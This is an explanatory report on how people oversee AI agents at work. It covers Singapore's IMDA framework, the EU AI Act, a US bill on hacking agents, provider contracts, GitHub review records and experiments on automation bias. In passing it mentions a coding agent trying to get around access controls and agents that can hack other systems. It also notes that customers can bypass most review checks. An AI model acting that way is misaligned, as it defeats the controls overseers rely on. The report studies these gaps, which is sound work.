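IMDA recommends approval checkpoints before high-stakes or irreversible actions and when an agent behaves unusually. Its example is a delivery agent that selects a route twice as long as the median. By the same logic, two equal payments to one supplier within a month could trigger a checkpoint, even if each is below the amount that normally requires approval.

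IMDA advises employers to keep requests to reviewers short and clear, without long logs. Version 1.5 adds that a request should state the risk of the action and may include a confidence score. The drawback of a short request is that users are unlikely to check what it leaves out. For the analyst, a good request would be short but show both invoices side by side. A confidence score would help her only if the agent tended to be less confident when it was wrong.

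When Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy asks a programmer to approve a complicated system command, it explains the command in plain language, including any side effects. For a database backup, it says that the command will save a compressed copy and leave the original unchanged. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy asks again even if the programmer has already approved that type of command. This protects programmers who gave a broad permission weeks ago and no longer think about it.

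Version 1.5 suggests that reviewers write a justification before they approve or reject high-risk actions. The analyst then has to give her reasons while she can still change her mind, and her written reasons are a better record than a click. Writing them also takes time, and people who must justify dozens of decisions a day will probably start pasting the same sentence.

Version 1.5 also introduced the advice to track rejection rates and response times. It suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ markedly from the norm, since this may be a sign of compromised oversight. This comparison could mislead an employer if nearly everyone in a department approves without reading, because the reviewer who stands out would be the one who reads. An employer would do better to plant a few known errors and see who finds them, or to have a second person repeat a sample of the reviews.

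IMDA notes that very fast responses may be a sign of review fatigue as well as automation bias. A manager should therefore look at the analyst's workload before deciding that she is careless. IMDA concedes that people cannot continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. But neither its five items of information nor its training list includes time for checking, so an employer could follow both lists and still give the analyst more work than she could review.

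The framework offers some protection when nobody is available. If an agent cannot reach its human supervisor, or tries something that no approval rule covers, the system should refuse the action by default. If the analyst were at lunch and did not respond, the system would block the action rather than treat her silence as approval.

The first version already advised organisations to introduce agents gradually, for example by giving them to trained or experienced users first. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies* describes how GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, introduced coding assistants in a similar way. GovTech first limited them to its own employees and low-risk systems and allowed no external tools. It used this phase to build central logging and monitoring, test the safeguards against attacks and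 reduce the mental load on the people who approve actions. Few employers will know how many approvals their staff can handle until they have tried, and a limited trial lets them find out while mistakes do less harm.

### Rules inside professional firms

Firms whose business depends on professional judgement have made the reviewer's duty more explicit. PwC Singapore's internal guidance treats text from the firm's report-writing agents as a first draft that supports professional judgement but does not replace it. The reviewer must check that the draft is accurate, complete and consistent with established methods. These checks are much more specific than an instruction to use AI responsibly, and a manager can later ask the reviewer about each one.

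At PwC, the reviewer shares responsibility for the draft with a "use case owner", who confirms that the agent suits the purpose and remains accountable for its responsible use and for adequate human oversight. If an error reaches a finished report, the firm can therefore ask whether the reviewer checked the draft properly and whether the owner had made proper review possible. A firm without such an owner would find it easier to blame only the reviewer.

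Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth. The agents read documents such as tax filings, company reports and dividend statements. They cannot start work by themselves or decide whether the bank accepts a client. People review the work after the agents have assessed the income and financial documents, and designated employees approve the final memo. The first review makes misread figures easier to spot, because someone who saw only the finished memo would have to reopen the documents to find them.

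The companies in these case studies described their own arrangements to IMDA, and the accounts contain no figures on how often their reviewers catch errors. The accounts are more useful as examples of clear duties than as evidence that the duties work.

### The European Union's literacy duty

The European Union's AI Act requires both the companies that supply AI systems and the organisations that use them, which it calls deployers, to take steps to develop their staff's knowledge of AI. Article 4 originally aimed at a "sufficient level" of AI literacy. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened that duty from 27 July 2026. Under the new wording, as quoted by 9am.works, organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy". They do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

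The duty is still compulsory. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes it as an obligation of means, so an organisation must make an appropriate effort but need not achieve a particular result. An employer that did nothing would breach the duty, but one whose analyst took a suitable course would not be in breach just because the analyst still could not recognise a duplicate invoice. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* adds that the measures should reflect people's technical knowledge, so showing accountants and programmers the same introductory video may not be enough.

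Article 4 covers staff and other people who operate AI systems on an organisation's behalf, so it would include a freelance bookkeeper who runs the company's invoice agent. The article places no duty on the user, not even to attend the training. Any such duty would have to come from the employer. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that the Commission and the member states have to support organisations in their efforts.

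The new wording of Article 4 is weak for people who have to check an agent's work because it focuses on what the employer offers rather than what users can do afterwards. A company can easily document that its analyst attended a course. It is harder to establish whether the analyst now finds four in five serious errors or only one in five, and Article 4 does not require the company to find out. An employer deciding what to teach could use Singapore's training list, which is more concrete.

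The Act's heavier duties, including those on human oversight, apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Most routine office agents, such as those that match invoices or draft internal reports, probably fall outside that class, but an agent that ranks job applicants is much more likely to fall within it. Agent Liability EU, an anonymous site whose account predates the Omnibus, says that deployers of other systems owe the literacy duty but not the duties in Article 26, which covers deployers of high-risk systems. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* reports that the European Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification, which may soon help organisations with borderline cases.

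Even for high-risk systems, the main duties have not begun. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that the compromise preceding the Omnibus set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Article 6(1), which concerns AI in products subject to EU safety rules. A&O Shearman confirms that the final law kept fixed delays rather than tying the start to readiness, as the Commission had planned. Until December 2027, a recruiter who relies on an agent and an analyst who reconciles invoices with one can expect much the same from this part of the Act, namely some measure to support their AI literacy.

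### Who pays, and the Senate bill on agents

Rules on training don't settle who bears the loss when a check fails. If an employee's mistake at work harms an outsider, the employer may be vicariously liable. Suppose the invoice agent sent one supplier's bank details to another and the analyst had approved the message. The injured supplier would probably seek compensation from the company rather than the analyst, because the company has more money and chose to use the agent.

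The double payment is different because the company itself has lost money. It can ask the supplier for a refund, and then it has to decide whether to discipline the analyst. A fair decision would consider whether she took reasonable care in the circumstances. Both sides could cite Singapore's framework. A manager could show that the analyst had learned about duplicate invoices and ignored a warning, while the analyst could show that nobody had told her about them, or that she had reported an impossible workload and received no answer.

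US Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. The bill would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to install reasonable safeguards on an agent that they knew, or had reason to know, could hack. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop either group.

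Accounts of the bill differ on how far it applies to individual users. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the operators as the businesses that run agents. Hawley referred more broadly to users in a newspaper article before the announcement, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, writing that his bill would make them liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". An employee who starts a company's agent is a user in the ordinary sense, but the company chose the agent and gave it access. If "operator" included her, she could face prosecution over a tool she had not chosen.

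Her liability would then depend largely on what the law required her to know. Nearly everyone who starts an agent does so knowingly, so a law that required only that would cover people who had no idea the agent might attack another system. A recklessness requirement would cover fewer people if it applied to the person, since recklessness normally means taking a serious risk that one is aware of. It makes little sense applied to the agent, which has no awareness of risk in the legal sense. A programmer who has seen her coding agent try to get around access controls, and still leaves it running overnight with the company's passwords, knows of a real risk and could stop the agent. Punishing her would be much easier to defend than punishing a colleague who had seen nothing unusual.

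The bill would not affect the invoice analyst, because paying a supplier twice is not hacking. It also would not cover most of the errors that agents make in offices, such as wrong figures, faulty code or messages sent to the wrong person.

The bill had apparently not passed by 9 November 2026, when Dickinson Wright was still describing what would happen if it did. Its prospects are doubtful, even with sponsors from both parties, because President Trump has repeatedly rejected proposals for more AI regulation. It is easy to confuse with the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051), a separate bill that Senator Mark Warner formally introduced on 21 July (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

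### The rules compared

| Instrument | Who must act | What the user is owed | What the user must do | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework, for people who interact with agents | The organisation that deploys the agent | Five items of information, including a human contact | Whatever the organisation specifies, such as double-checking information | No |
| Singapore's framework, for people who build agents into their work | The same organisation, with product teams educating users | The same information, plus training on agents, oversight and skill loss | Use agents responsibly, attend training, follow policies and report problems | No |
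| EU AI Act, Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Measures that support AI literacy, with no guaranteed level | Nothing directly | Yes, in its present form since 27 July 2026 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Reasonable safeguards against hacking, from developers who knew or should have known of the danger | If users count as operators, avoid knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage | No, it had not passed by 9 November 2026 |
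| PwC Singapore's internal guidance on report drafts | The use case owner, the central AI team and reviewers | A suitable tool and adequate arrangements for oversight | Check accuracy, completeness and method before anyone relies on a draft | Only within the firm |

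## What service terms and software records assign to the user

Someone has to accept the provider's terms of service before anyone can use an AI agent. These contracts are binding, unlike Singapore's framework, and they apply to ordinary errors as well as hacking. Most make the customer responsible for whatever the agent produces. They rarely define what counts as a proper check of that output, and programmers' tools keep little evidence that anyone checked it.

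### Rights and responsibility in the same contract

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compared 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude and ChatGPT, as of February 2026. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted their clauses into four groups: ownership, responsibility and liability, the provider's use of data, and the treatment of automated or delegated use. They discussed ambiguous clauses until they agreed. For example, they classed OpenAI's statement that users own the output under ownership, and its requirement that users evaluate the output for accuracy under responsibility.

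Across the collection, Treude found that providers typically give users whatever rights they themselves hold in the generated code, so users can change it or build it into a product, but make users responsible for its correctness, its legality and the consequences of using it. GitHub's Copilot terms, for instance, require users to make sure that a suggestion doesn't break the law or infringe anyone's intellectual property or privacy. A programmer can test whether code runs but can rarely tell from reading it whether it resembles someone else's licensed work.

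OpenAI also forbids users from presenting output as human work when it is not. A consultant who told a client that she wrote AI-generated code herself would breach OpenAI's terms even if the code was flawless.

Treude points out that these contracts treat delegation as ordinary use, so a user has the same responsibility whether she accepted one suggested line or left an agent to rewrite twenty files. He considers this reasonable for a tool that works under close supervision, but doubts that it suits agents that plan and carry out larger changes alone. He presents his findings as preliminary, and the evidence is uneven. The paper's only Amazon document was a service level agreement from April 2023, which it does not quote.

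### Who pays when something goes wrong

The contracts differ more over what happens when somebody sues. Several contain an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses. Replit's users must cover any loss Replit suffers because of their use of its platform. JetBrains limits the promise to claims about the user's inputs and outputs, including their combination with other data. Cursor's version covers unauthorised use, breaches of the law or of other people's rights, and content the user submits.

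OpenAI indemnifies enterprise customers against certain claims about output, but not if they disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The indemnity also excludes beta services. An employee who switches off a filter could therefore leave her company without this protection, and she has no reason to expect this unless the company has warned her.

Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the user has paid, whichever is greater. A subscriber who has paid less than $100 could recover at most 2% of a $5,000 loss.

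Anthropic's consumer terms cover its coding agent, Claude Code, when people use it through an individual plan, and its commercial terms cover use through a team or enterprise plan. The consumer terms make users responsible for all "Actions", which include operating software and interacting with other systems. A programmer who uses her own subscription at work has therefore personally accepted a responsibility that a colleague on the company's plan has not.

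Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* make the business customer responsible for all activity under its account. The customer must also warn its users not to rely on factual claims without checking them independently. An employer that signs this contract must therefore give its staff this warning, which is very general.

In most workplaces, the "user" in the provider's contract is the employer. The contract divides losses between the provider and the employer but does not establish whether an employee was careless, so a manager who cites it as proof of the employee's fault has misread it.

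Meta takes a similar approach with businesses that advertise on Facebook or serve customers on WhatsApp. Under its updated Commercial Terms, effective 30 October 2026, customers are "solely responsible for and assume any and all risks associated with such AI ...", as quoted in National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms*. The clause also covers any content those features produce. Continued business use counts as acceptance, so a company that objects has to stop using Meta's products commercially.

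Meta's separate Business AI Terms add an indemnity that includes lawyers' fees. In an example from National Law Review, a company's WhatsApp agent misstates the company's refund policy. The company may then face the customer's claim and also have to pay for Meta's defence. The clause doesn't distinguish between errors caused by an outdated policy the company supplied and errors the model invented. The indemnity is harder to justify for invented errors, because only Meta can see how the model works and change it.

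British contracts appear to follow the same pattern. Mondaq's *Spotlight On Agentic AI*, an overview based on legal practice, reports that suppliers often add a few terms about agents to a standard software contract and usually refuse to guarantee accuracy. UK law implies a duty of reasonable care and skill, but it covers how the supplier developed the agent, not whether the results are correct. Contracts often replace this duty with one to follow good industry practice. Mondaq suggests that this might include documenting known limitations for users, which would give an employer some basis for demanding the information its staff need.

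In the United States, general law often leads to the same result without a special clause. Dickinson Wright notes that the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. Under a uniform act that nearly every state has adopted, an electronic agent can also make a binding contract that no human has reviewed. An agent that clicks "I agree" during a task may therefore commit the company to another set of terms.

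Employees may not know what the terms require of them. Treude found that the duties to verify output and comply with licences rarely appear in the product or its developer documentation. Users see the terms when they open an account, and the main disclaimers are in capital letters deep in a long legal text. If the employer opened the account, the programmer may never see the terms. A sentence about these duties beside the approval button would reach more of the people who check the output.

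### One code change from assignment to deployment

Suppose the company responds to the double payment by adding a duplicate check to its payment software, and a programmer gives the job to GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) examines how companies document each step of such a change. It uses 121 items, some of them duplicates, on four coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The items include product manuals, descriptions of platform controls, and 18 policy documents from seven providers.

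The study divided the work into nine events and looked for five things: who may act, who did act, who must check, who bears the consequence, and what record remains. The preprint appeared in August and was revised in September, but it has not been peer-reviewed. It covers only documents, so it shows what companies publish about their products, not how programmers use them.

On GitHub, a commit is a saved change to the code. A pull request is a proposal to add one or more commits to the main version, and merging adds them. The table shows how this works for the Copilot agent.

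| Step | Who may act | Who must check | What record remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigning the task | A person with write access to the code | No check at this step | The assignment |
| Planning | The agent | Nobody, though a person can read the plan | The plan, in the agent's session |
| Writing the change | The agent | No check at this step | A signed commit with a link to the session log |
| Opening a pull request | The agent | No check at this step | The pull request |
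| Running automated tests | A person with write access, who releases them | That person, by default | The test run itself |
| Review | A reviewer | The reviewer, but only as advice | A comment, if the reviewer submits one |
| Approval | Someone other than the agent and the person who assigned the task | That person, if the company requires approvals | An entry for the submitted review |
| Merging | A person | A person, because the agent cannot approve or merge its own pull request | The merge |
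| Deployment, when the code goes into use | Reviewers whom the company has named | Those reviewers, if the company has set this up | Their approval |

The customer, not GitHub, bears the consequences at all nine steps. The contract covers the agent's output as a whole and does not distinguish between writing a change, approving it and putting it into use.

GitHub does not let the programmer who assigned the task approve the result, so that code still needs a second person's approval where a company requires one. In such a company, a colleague has to approve the duplicate check. The colleague can review the code without the programmer's assumptions, but may not know what the programmer asked for, such as whether two invoices with slightly different reference numbers should count as duplicates. The colleague might find the answer in the session log, given time to read it.

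Some required checks take very little effort. By default, the tests do not run until someone with write access clicks a button. GitHub advises that person to read the code first, but the button works even if they haven't. A company can also remove this step.

An approval can also cover code that the approver never saw. GitHub lets users set a pull request to merge automatically once it has the required approvals and has passed its tests, which may happen after the approver has moved on. If someone without write access adds changes in the meantime, GitHub cancels the automatic merge, but not if the changes come from someone with write access or from an agent working on the same branch. Two optional settings, one of which cancels old approvals when the code changes, would stop these later changes from merging under the earlier approval. Farrag and Saber infer that both are off by default. If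 they are off, it would be unfair to blame the approver for a fault that someone added later.

The rule that a person must merge the pull request also has an exception. Farrag and Saber found, on a page outside their main collection, that a user can tell a Copilot session to fix whatever is blocking a pull request and merge it as soon as GitHub allows. The user still gives the order, but possibly before the final version of the code exists.

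The other agents have checks at different points. Devin recommends but does not require human review before a merge, and it requires explicit approval for every deployment through its own hosting feature. Claude Code generally only advises people to review changes before merging, but in its "auto mode" a second model blocks the agent from merging a pull request that no human has approved, until a person retries the action by hand. Auto mode is the default on some individual and team plans but not on enterprise plans, so the same programmer may meet different checks on different accounts. Anthropic also warns that the agent can lose a limit the user has stated if the system shortens the conversation and drops the message containing it.

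### No record that anyone checked

Many providers' terms make the user responsible for checking the agent's output. Farrag and Saber's main finding is that nothing in the documentation they collected describes a record that would show the user had done so. The documented records show only that somebody submitted a review or merged a change, not whether that person read the code.

GitHub's audit log records activity across an organisation's projects. Its entry for a submitted review has no field for what the reviewer examined, or for whether they approved the change or only commented on it. GitHub keeps these entries for 180 days, so an auditor who checked the log seven months later would find no entry for the review, even though the pull request and the merge have no stated expiry date. If the reviewer looked at the change and merged it without submitting a review, the log would never have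 contained an entry for one.

An hour of testing leaves the same log entry as a glance, which is bad for careful employees. A manager who wants to excuse people who checked properly first has to find out who did, and a careful reviewer may have no evidence to support her account.

Claims that something does not exist, like this one, are easy to get wrong. Farrag and Saber made eight other claims of this kind, and new readers of the documents refuted five of them. The claim about missing records held up when readers went through the full set of pages, although Farrag and Saber did not test it by the same procedure as the other eight. It also applies only to published documentation, so the study does not cover any review notes or checklists that a company keeps for itself.

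Approvals were weak evidence of careful checking long before agents existed. Farrag and Saber cite earlier research on three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, which found more defects after release in parts of the software where few reviewers had participated in reviewing changes. This does not prove that thin review caused the defects, but it is a reason to want more evidence of checking than a recorded approval. In a newer study, Peralta and colleagues inspected 717 agent-written pull requests by hand and found no visible trace of interaction in 5.5% of the merged ones. Somebody may have read those changes without leaving a comment.

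### When an agent gives the approval

Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, sells a product that can approve code changes by itself. The customer sets the highest level of risk it may approve. For each pull request, the product estimates the risk and considers the findings of other AI reviewers and the customer's policies. If the change is within the limit, the product can approve it without a person reading the code. It withholds approval if an AI reviewer has reported a problem that needs human attention. Cursor states that the product does not replace a full code review.

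Cursor's terms, last updated on 13 August 2026, make the user "responsible for evaluating, and bearing all risks associated with, the use of any Suggestions". Another clause makes the user solely responsible for the effects of a feature that runs generated code without human confirmation, and for adequate safeguards, testing and monitoring. Neither clause mentions an agent that approves code.

Farrag and Saber do not regard this as a contradiction. On an ordinary reading, a customer can delegate the evaluation and remain responsible for it, as it would if it hired an outside reviewer. They object that the record of an approval looks the same whether a person or Cursor's product made the judgement.

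The customer's actual decision was to set a risk limit. Whoever set it should be able to explain why it was so high and what evidence supported it, and to say whether anyone reviewed a sample of the approved changes. Blaming them for a bug in code that nobody had asked them to read would make them a moral crumple zone.

The records could make that mistake more likely. An automation that approves changes runs under the account of the person who configured it until the team moves it to a shared account. GitHub's log has a field that marks an actor as an AI agent, but Farrag and Saber found no page stating that GitHub would apply it to Cursor's shared account. An agent with approval rights can also dismiss a person's review.

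Simple bots have approved and merged changes for years. GitHub publishes instructions for merging software updates automatically according to the type of update. These bots follow a fixed rule and do not assess the code, so their users know that a bot's approval is not evidence of the code's quality. Cursor's product assesses each change, so it may catch more errors, but its approval is also easier to mistake for a human reviewer's judgement. On 1 September 2026, GitHub announced that its Copilot reviewer could also approve changes if an administrator turns the feature on.

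### Who appears as the author

A reviewer who knows that an agent wrote a change can look for the errors agents usually make. Whether the reviewer knows depends partly on the tool. GitHub lists the Copilot agent as the author of a commit and the person who assigned the task as co-author. Claude Code adds a line to the commit that names the model as a co-author, but users can turn this off. When Claude Code answers a reviewer's comment, the reply appears under the user's GitHub account, with a label in the text. Cursor's cloud agents sign their commits. The signature shows that the code came from Cursor, but not whether Cursor counts the person or the agent as the author.

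Git, the system underneath these tools, lets people add labelled lines to a commit, but Farrag and Saber found no standard label for an agent's work in Git's or GitHub's official documentation. Each provider therefore decides how to disclose its agent's part. A company that uses several agents would need its own rule, such as requiring every pull request to state which agent wrote the code and who checked it. Without such a rule, a missing label could mean that a person wrote the code or that somebody had turned the label off.

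### Contracts that do not match the software

The differences between the providers' contracts are hard to explain. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before use. Farrag and Saber searched three documents for large business customers, and none contains this duty, although these customers probably run the most agents. Under a heading about shared responsibility, the business terms make the customer "solely responsible for any application or agent" it creates with GitHub's AI services.

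Anthropic includes a duty to check in both its consumer and its commercial terms, and Sourcegraph, which also sells coding tools to businesses, includes one in a supplement of only 647 words. GitHub's business terms may lack the duty because some business contracts leave it to general commercial law. The duty may also be in Microsoft documents that GitHub's terms refer to, which Farrag and Saber did not collect. Replit disclaims responsibility for accuracy without telling users to check anything, so the user still bears the loss but can't tell from the terms how much checking Replit expects.

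None of the 18 policy documents mentions any of the nine steps in the programming sense. Where "approval" appears, it refers to approving things like a legal settlement or a payment method, and "assignment" means transferring the contract or a licence. Farrag and Saber propose that providers name each mode in which an agent approves or executes code without confirmation, and state what the user has to do in that mode. The programmer adding the duplicate check could then find out whether she had to read the code, test it or only set a sensible limit.

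For now, the employer has to make these choices through the software's settings. Farrag and Saber identified 15 mechanisms that block work until it has been checked, and customers can turn off, leave off or bypass 13 of them. For nine, they had to infer the default because the documentation did not state it clearly. A company that wants a second person to check every change should therefore confirm that required approvals are on, that new code cancels old approvals and that administrators cannot bypass the rule. Programmers also need to know which settings are in force, because a reviewer may read code less carefully if she wrongly believes that a colleague must check it after her.

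Better records are technically possible. Treude suggests keeping the prompts, the agent's tool calls and the model version, so that a reviewer can trace a change back to what the agent did. GitHub already records a reason for each action its agents take when sorting incoming bug reports and requests, but not for code changes. Recording what the human reviewer did is harder because, as Farrag and Saber acknowledge, a compulsory note may show only that someone complied with the rule. A note listing the old invoices a reviewer used to test the duplicate check would be more useful than a ticked box, because a manager could repeat the test.

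## Experiments on accountability and care in checking

Software records rarely show whether a reviewer read what she approved. Researchers can test this by planting errors in the work and counting how many she catches. They can then change what they tell her about the work, or about her own accountability, and count again. Such experiments give mixed support to the idea that people check better when they are held accountable. They also suggest that some ways of describing an agent may make people feel less responsible for its mistakes.

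### Accountability in the cockpit

Some of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, distinguishes two errors people make with automated aids. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's wrong advice without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. The analyst would have made an omission error if the agent had never mentioned the duplicate invoice and she had not looked for one. She would have made a commission error if the agent had recommended both payments and she had agreed, although her screen showed only one delivery.

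One of Skitka's experiments measured both errors in 80 students. In a simulated flight, the students had to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Out of 100 events, the aid missed six and gave wrong advice on another six. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice an average of 3.92 times out of six.

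Distrusting the aid did not protect the students from its failures. Skitka had told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were, and they estimated the aid's reliability at about 81%, when it was actually 94%. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Judging them only on the aid's failures would therefore wrongly suggest that they should have ignored it.

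That experiment did not vary accountability, but others by the same group did. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tested whether social accountability, the expectation of having to answer to other people, reduces automation bias in two groups of participants. They report results for people who saw themselves as accountable, who may not be the same people the researchers had told to expect questions.

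Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated scenarios that gave them opportunities for both kinds of error. The accountability the researchers imposed had no significant effect on the pilots' performance. A difference emerged only in a later analysis, which looked at whether pilots said they felt accountable for their performance.

Feeling accountable may have made those pilots more careful, but conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. The imposed accountability may have added little because pilots already expect to answer for what they do. Similarly, reminding an analyst who signs for payments every week that she is responsible may not change much. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that accountability could improve performance.

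Checking was also easy in the students' task, because they could compare the aid's advice with a gauge that was always right. Someone who reviews a budget drafted by an agent has no such gauge and has to work out from the figures whether something is wrong.

### One set of documents, three labels

Some employers now describe their AI agents as employees. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance. Of these, 31% said their leadership presents AI as an employee or teammate, and 23% said their organisation lists AI agents on its organisation chart or a chart of who does which work. The practice was most common in large firms and in technology and finance. The researchers recruited the managers through a professional expert network, so the percentages may not hold for managers in general.

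Wiles and colleagues expected checking to depend on whether the AI was described as a tool or an "employee". A manager who uses a tool is likely to see the output as her own work, as she would with a spreadsheet. If an "employee" produced it, she may feel that she is supervising someone else's work and that the mistakes are theirs. She would be partly right about a human employee, but the company cannot discipline an AI agent. Wiles and colleagues call this mismatch an accountability wedge, in which people assign responsibility to something that can't bear the consequences.

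About a week after the survey, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment. The researchers excluded 44 who failed an attention check, leaving 813. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Managers in human resources reviewed job descriptions, and managers in finance reviewed budgets. The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the managers had used an AI tool to draft the documents. They told a second group that the author was ALEX-3, an AI employee who reported to the manager, and a third group that it was Alex, a human employee. The documents were the same across the groups.

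The main measure of care was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors) and recall (the share of the planted errors that the manager found).

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, eight of them correctly. Her precision is 67% (8 of 12), her recall is 40% (8 of 20) and her F1 score is 0.50. Flagging every line would give her perfect recall but very low precision, so her F1 score would be low.

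On average, the label made no significant difference to any of the main outcomes. Managers who thought they were checking an AI tool's work found 41% of the planted errors, and the other two groups were within half a percentage point of that. Judging by the standard errors in the draft, the AI-employee label probably raised or lowered the average F1 score by no more than about four points on a 100-point scale.

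For an employer, the low catch rate may matter more than the label. Experienced people who regularly review such documents at work missed well over half of the errors, whoever they thought had written the documents. They might have done better with much more than four minutes per document, but many approvals at work get less.

The results differed among managers whose employers already list AI agents on their organisation charts. The table shows the effect of calling the author an AI employee rather than a tool, both for this subgroup and for all managers.

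| Measure | Subgroup: level with the tool label | Subgroup: change with the AI-employee label | All managers: change with the AI-employee label |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | Down 0.07 | Almost none |
| Planted errors found | 37% | Down 7 points | Almost none |
| Requests for further review, with a stake | 50% | Up 22 points | Up 2 points |
| Accountability the manager accepted | 51% | Down 9 points | Down 1.5 points |
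| Accountability assigned to the AI system | 19% | Up 8 points | Up 3 points |

Managers in the subgroup found fewer errors, with an F1 score 16% lower than with the tool label. They also requested review 44% more often and accepted less of the responsibility. Outside the subgroup, the label had little effect on any of these.

For the last two rows, managers divided 100 points of accountability among themselves, their team, the AI system, their leadership and anyone else. Their answers show where they felt responsibility lay, which may differ from where their employers would put it. When managers thought a human had drafted the documents, they gave their team about 12 points more than with the tool label, but gave themselves only about three points less. They felt almost as responsible even though a human subordinate could have shared the blame.

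### When asking for a second review is sensible

Wiles interprets the increase in requests for review as an attempt to pass on the work, saying in HRD's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee* that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". The design of the experiment also allows a more charitable interpretation.

The researchers first offered managers an extra reviewer for free, and nearly everyone accepted. They then repeated the offer with tickets at stake. Managers who asked for a review gained three tickets if they had found fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had found more than half. Those who declined kept the tickets they had. The second offer therefore rewarded managers for judging their own work correctly.

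Wiles and colleagues also measured how often the managers' requests matched their performance. In the subgroup, the AI-employee label improved the match by about 17 percentage points. These managers may have realised that they had checked badly. Or they may have asked more often for some other reason and been right because most managers were probably below half anyway. The data don't show which explanation is correct, but neither suggests that people were simply shirking their duty.

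In the invoice case, an analyst who has not read everything behaves responsibly if she says so when she asks a colleague to look. But if the colleague assumes that she has already made a full check and only skims the rest, two people will have approved the payment without either of them comparing the invoices.

### How far to trust the subgroup result

The researchers assigned the labels at random, but they could not assign managers to companies. Managers whose firms list agents on a chart tended to work in larger organisations, hold less senior posts and use AI more often. Any of these differences could explain why the label affected these managers more. Wiles and colleagues tested daily AI use, the technology industry and company size, and found that none produced the same pattern. Their tables do not include the same test for seniority.

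The subgroup was also small. If it made up 23% of the 813, as it did in the survey, it had about 187 members, or roughly 60 for each label. The contrast between the two kinds of company was statistically significant at the 1% level for requests for review and at the 5% level for the F1 score. It reached only the 10% level for the two shifts in accountability, which is weak evidence. In the draft, the researchers report that they registered their outcomes in advance, but not whether they registered the split by organisation chart. A split that researchers choose after seeing the data is more likely to show a difference by chance.

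The descriptions differed in time on the team as well as in the word "employee". Managers in the tool group read that they had recently started using the tool, while ALEX-3 was described as having been on the team for six months. Managers might check ALEX-3 less closely because it seemed to have a track record. But the human Alex had also been there for six months, and managers in the subgroup did not check his documents any less carefully than the tool's. Time on the team is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

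Some managers also seem to have missed the description. About a quarter of those in the tool group could not correctly say afterwards who had drafted the documents. The description could not have influenced managers who missed it, which could have hidden a small average effect.

The subgroup result is therefore a plausible hypothesis that needs a larger experiment designed to test it. Wiles and colleagues reasonably suggest that the label would matter only in some companies because managers take an "AI employee" seriously only where the company has made it official. Even without that test, employers have little reason to use the label. In the experiment, it did not make managers significantly more eager to adopt AI or spend time learning about it, or more likely to see it as a way to become more productive.

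Many readers will have seen a simpler version of these findings. *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (O’Donnell, 2026) says that people caught 18% fewer errors when an "AI employee" had supposedly done the work, but doesn't mention that the average effect was not significant. Fortune (2026) reported that putting agents on organisation charts was making human employees worse at their jobs. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* gives the same 18% and mentions neither the average nor the subgroup, although several of the researchers work for BCG, a consulting firm. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, including Wiles, also leave out the average in their short summary for the firm's research institute.

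The 18% probably refers to the share of errors found, which fell from 37% to about 30% in the subgroup, and the 16% to the F1 score. Both figures describe managers in fewer than a quarter of the organisations. A finance director who read only the general version might blame a label for careless reviews that are due much more to deadlines.

Other accounts were more careful. Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, reports that the differences between the groups were generally insignificant, and HRD says the label "barely" mattered for most managers. But both suggest that managers checked a human's work most carefully, which the average scores in the draft do not support. The draft is dated March 2026 and is marked preliminary. HRD describes a version published in July with a slightly different title and the same 16% reduction.

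### Instructions that leave the cheating to the machine

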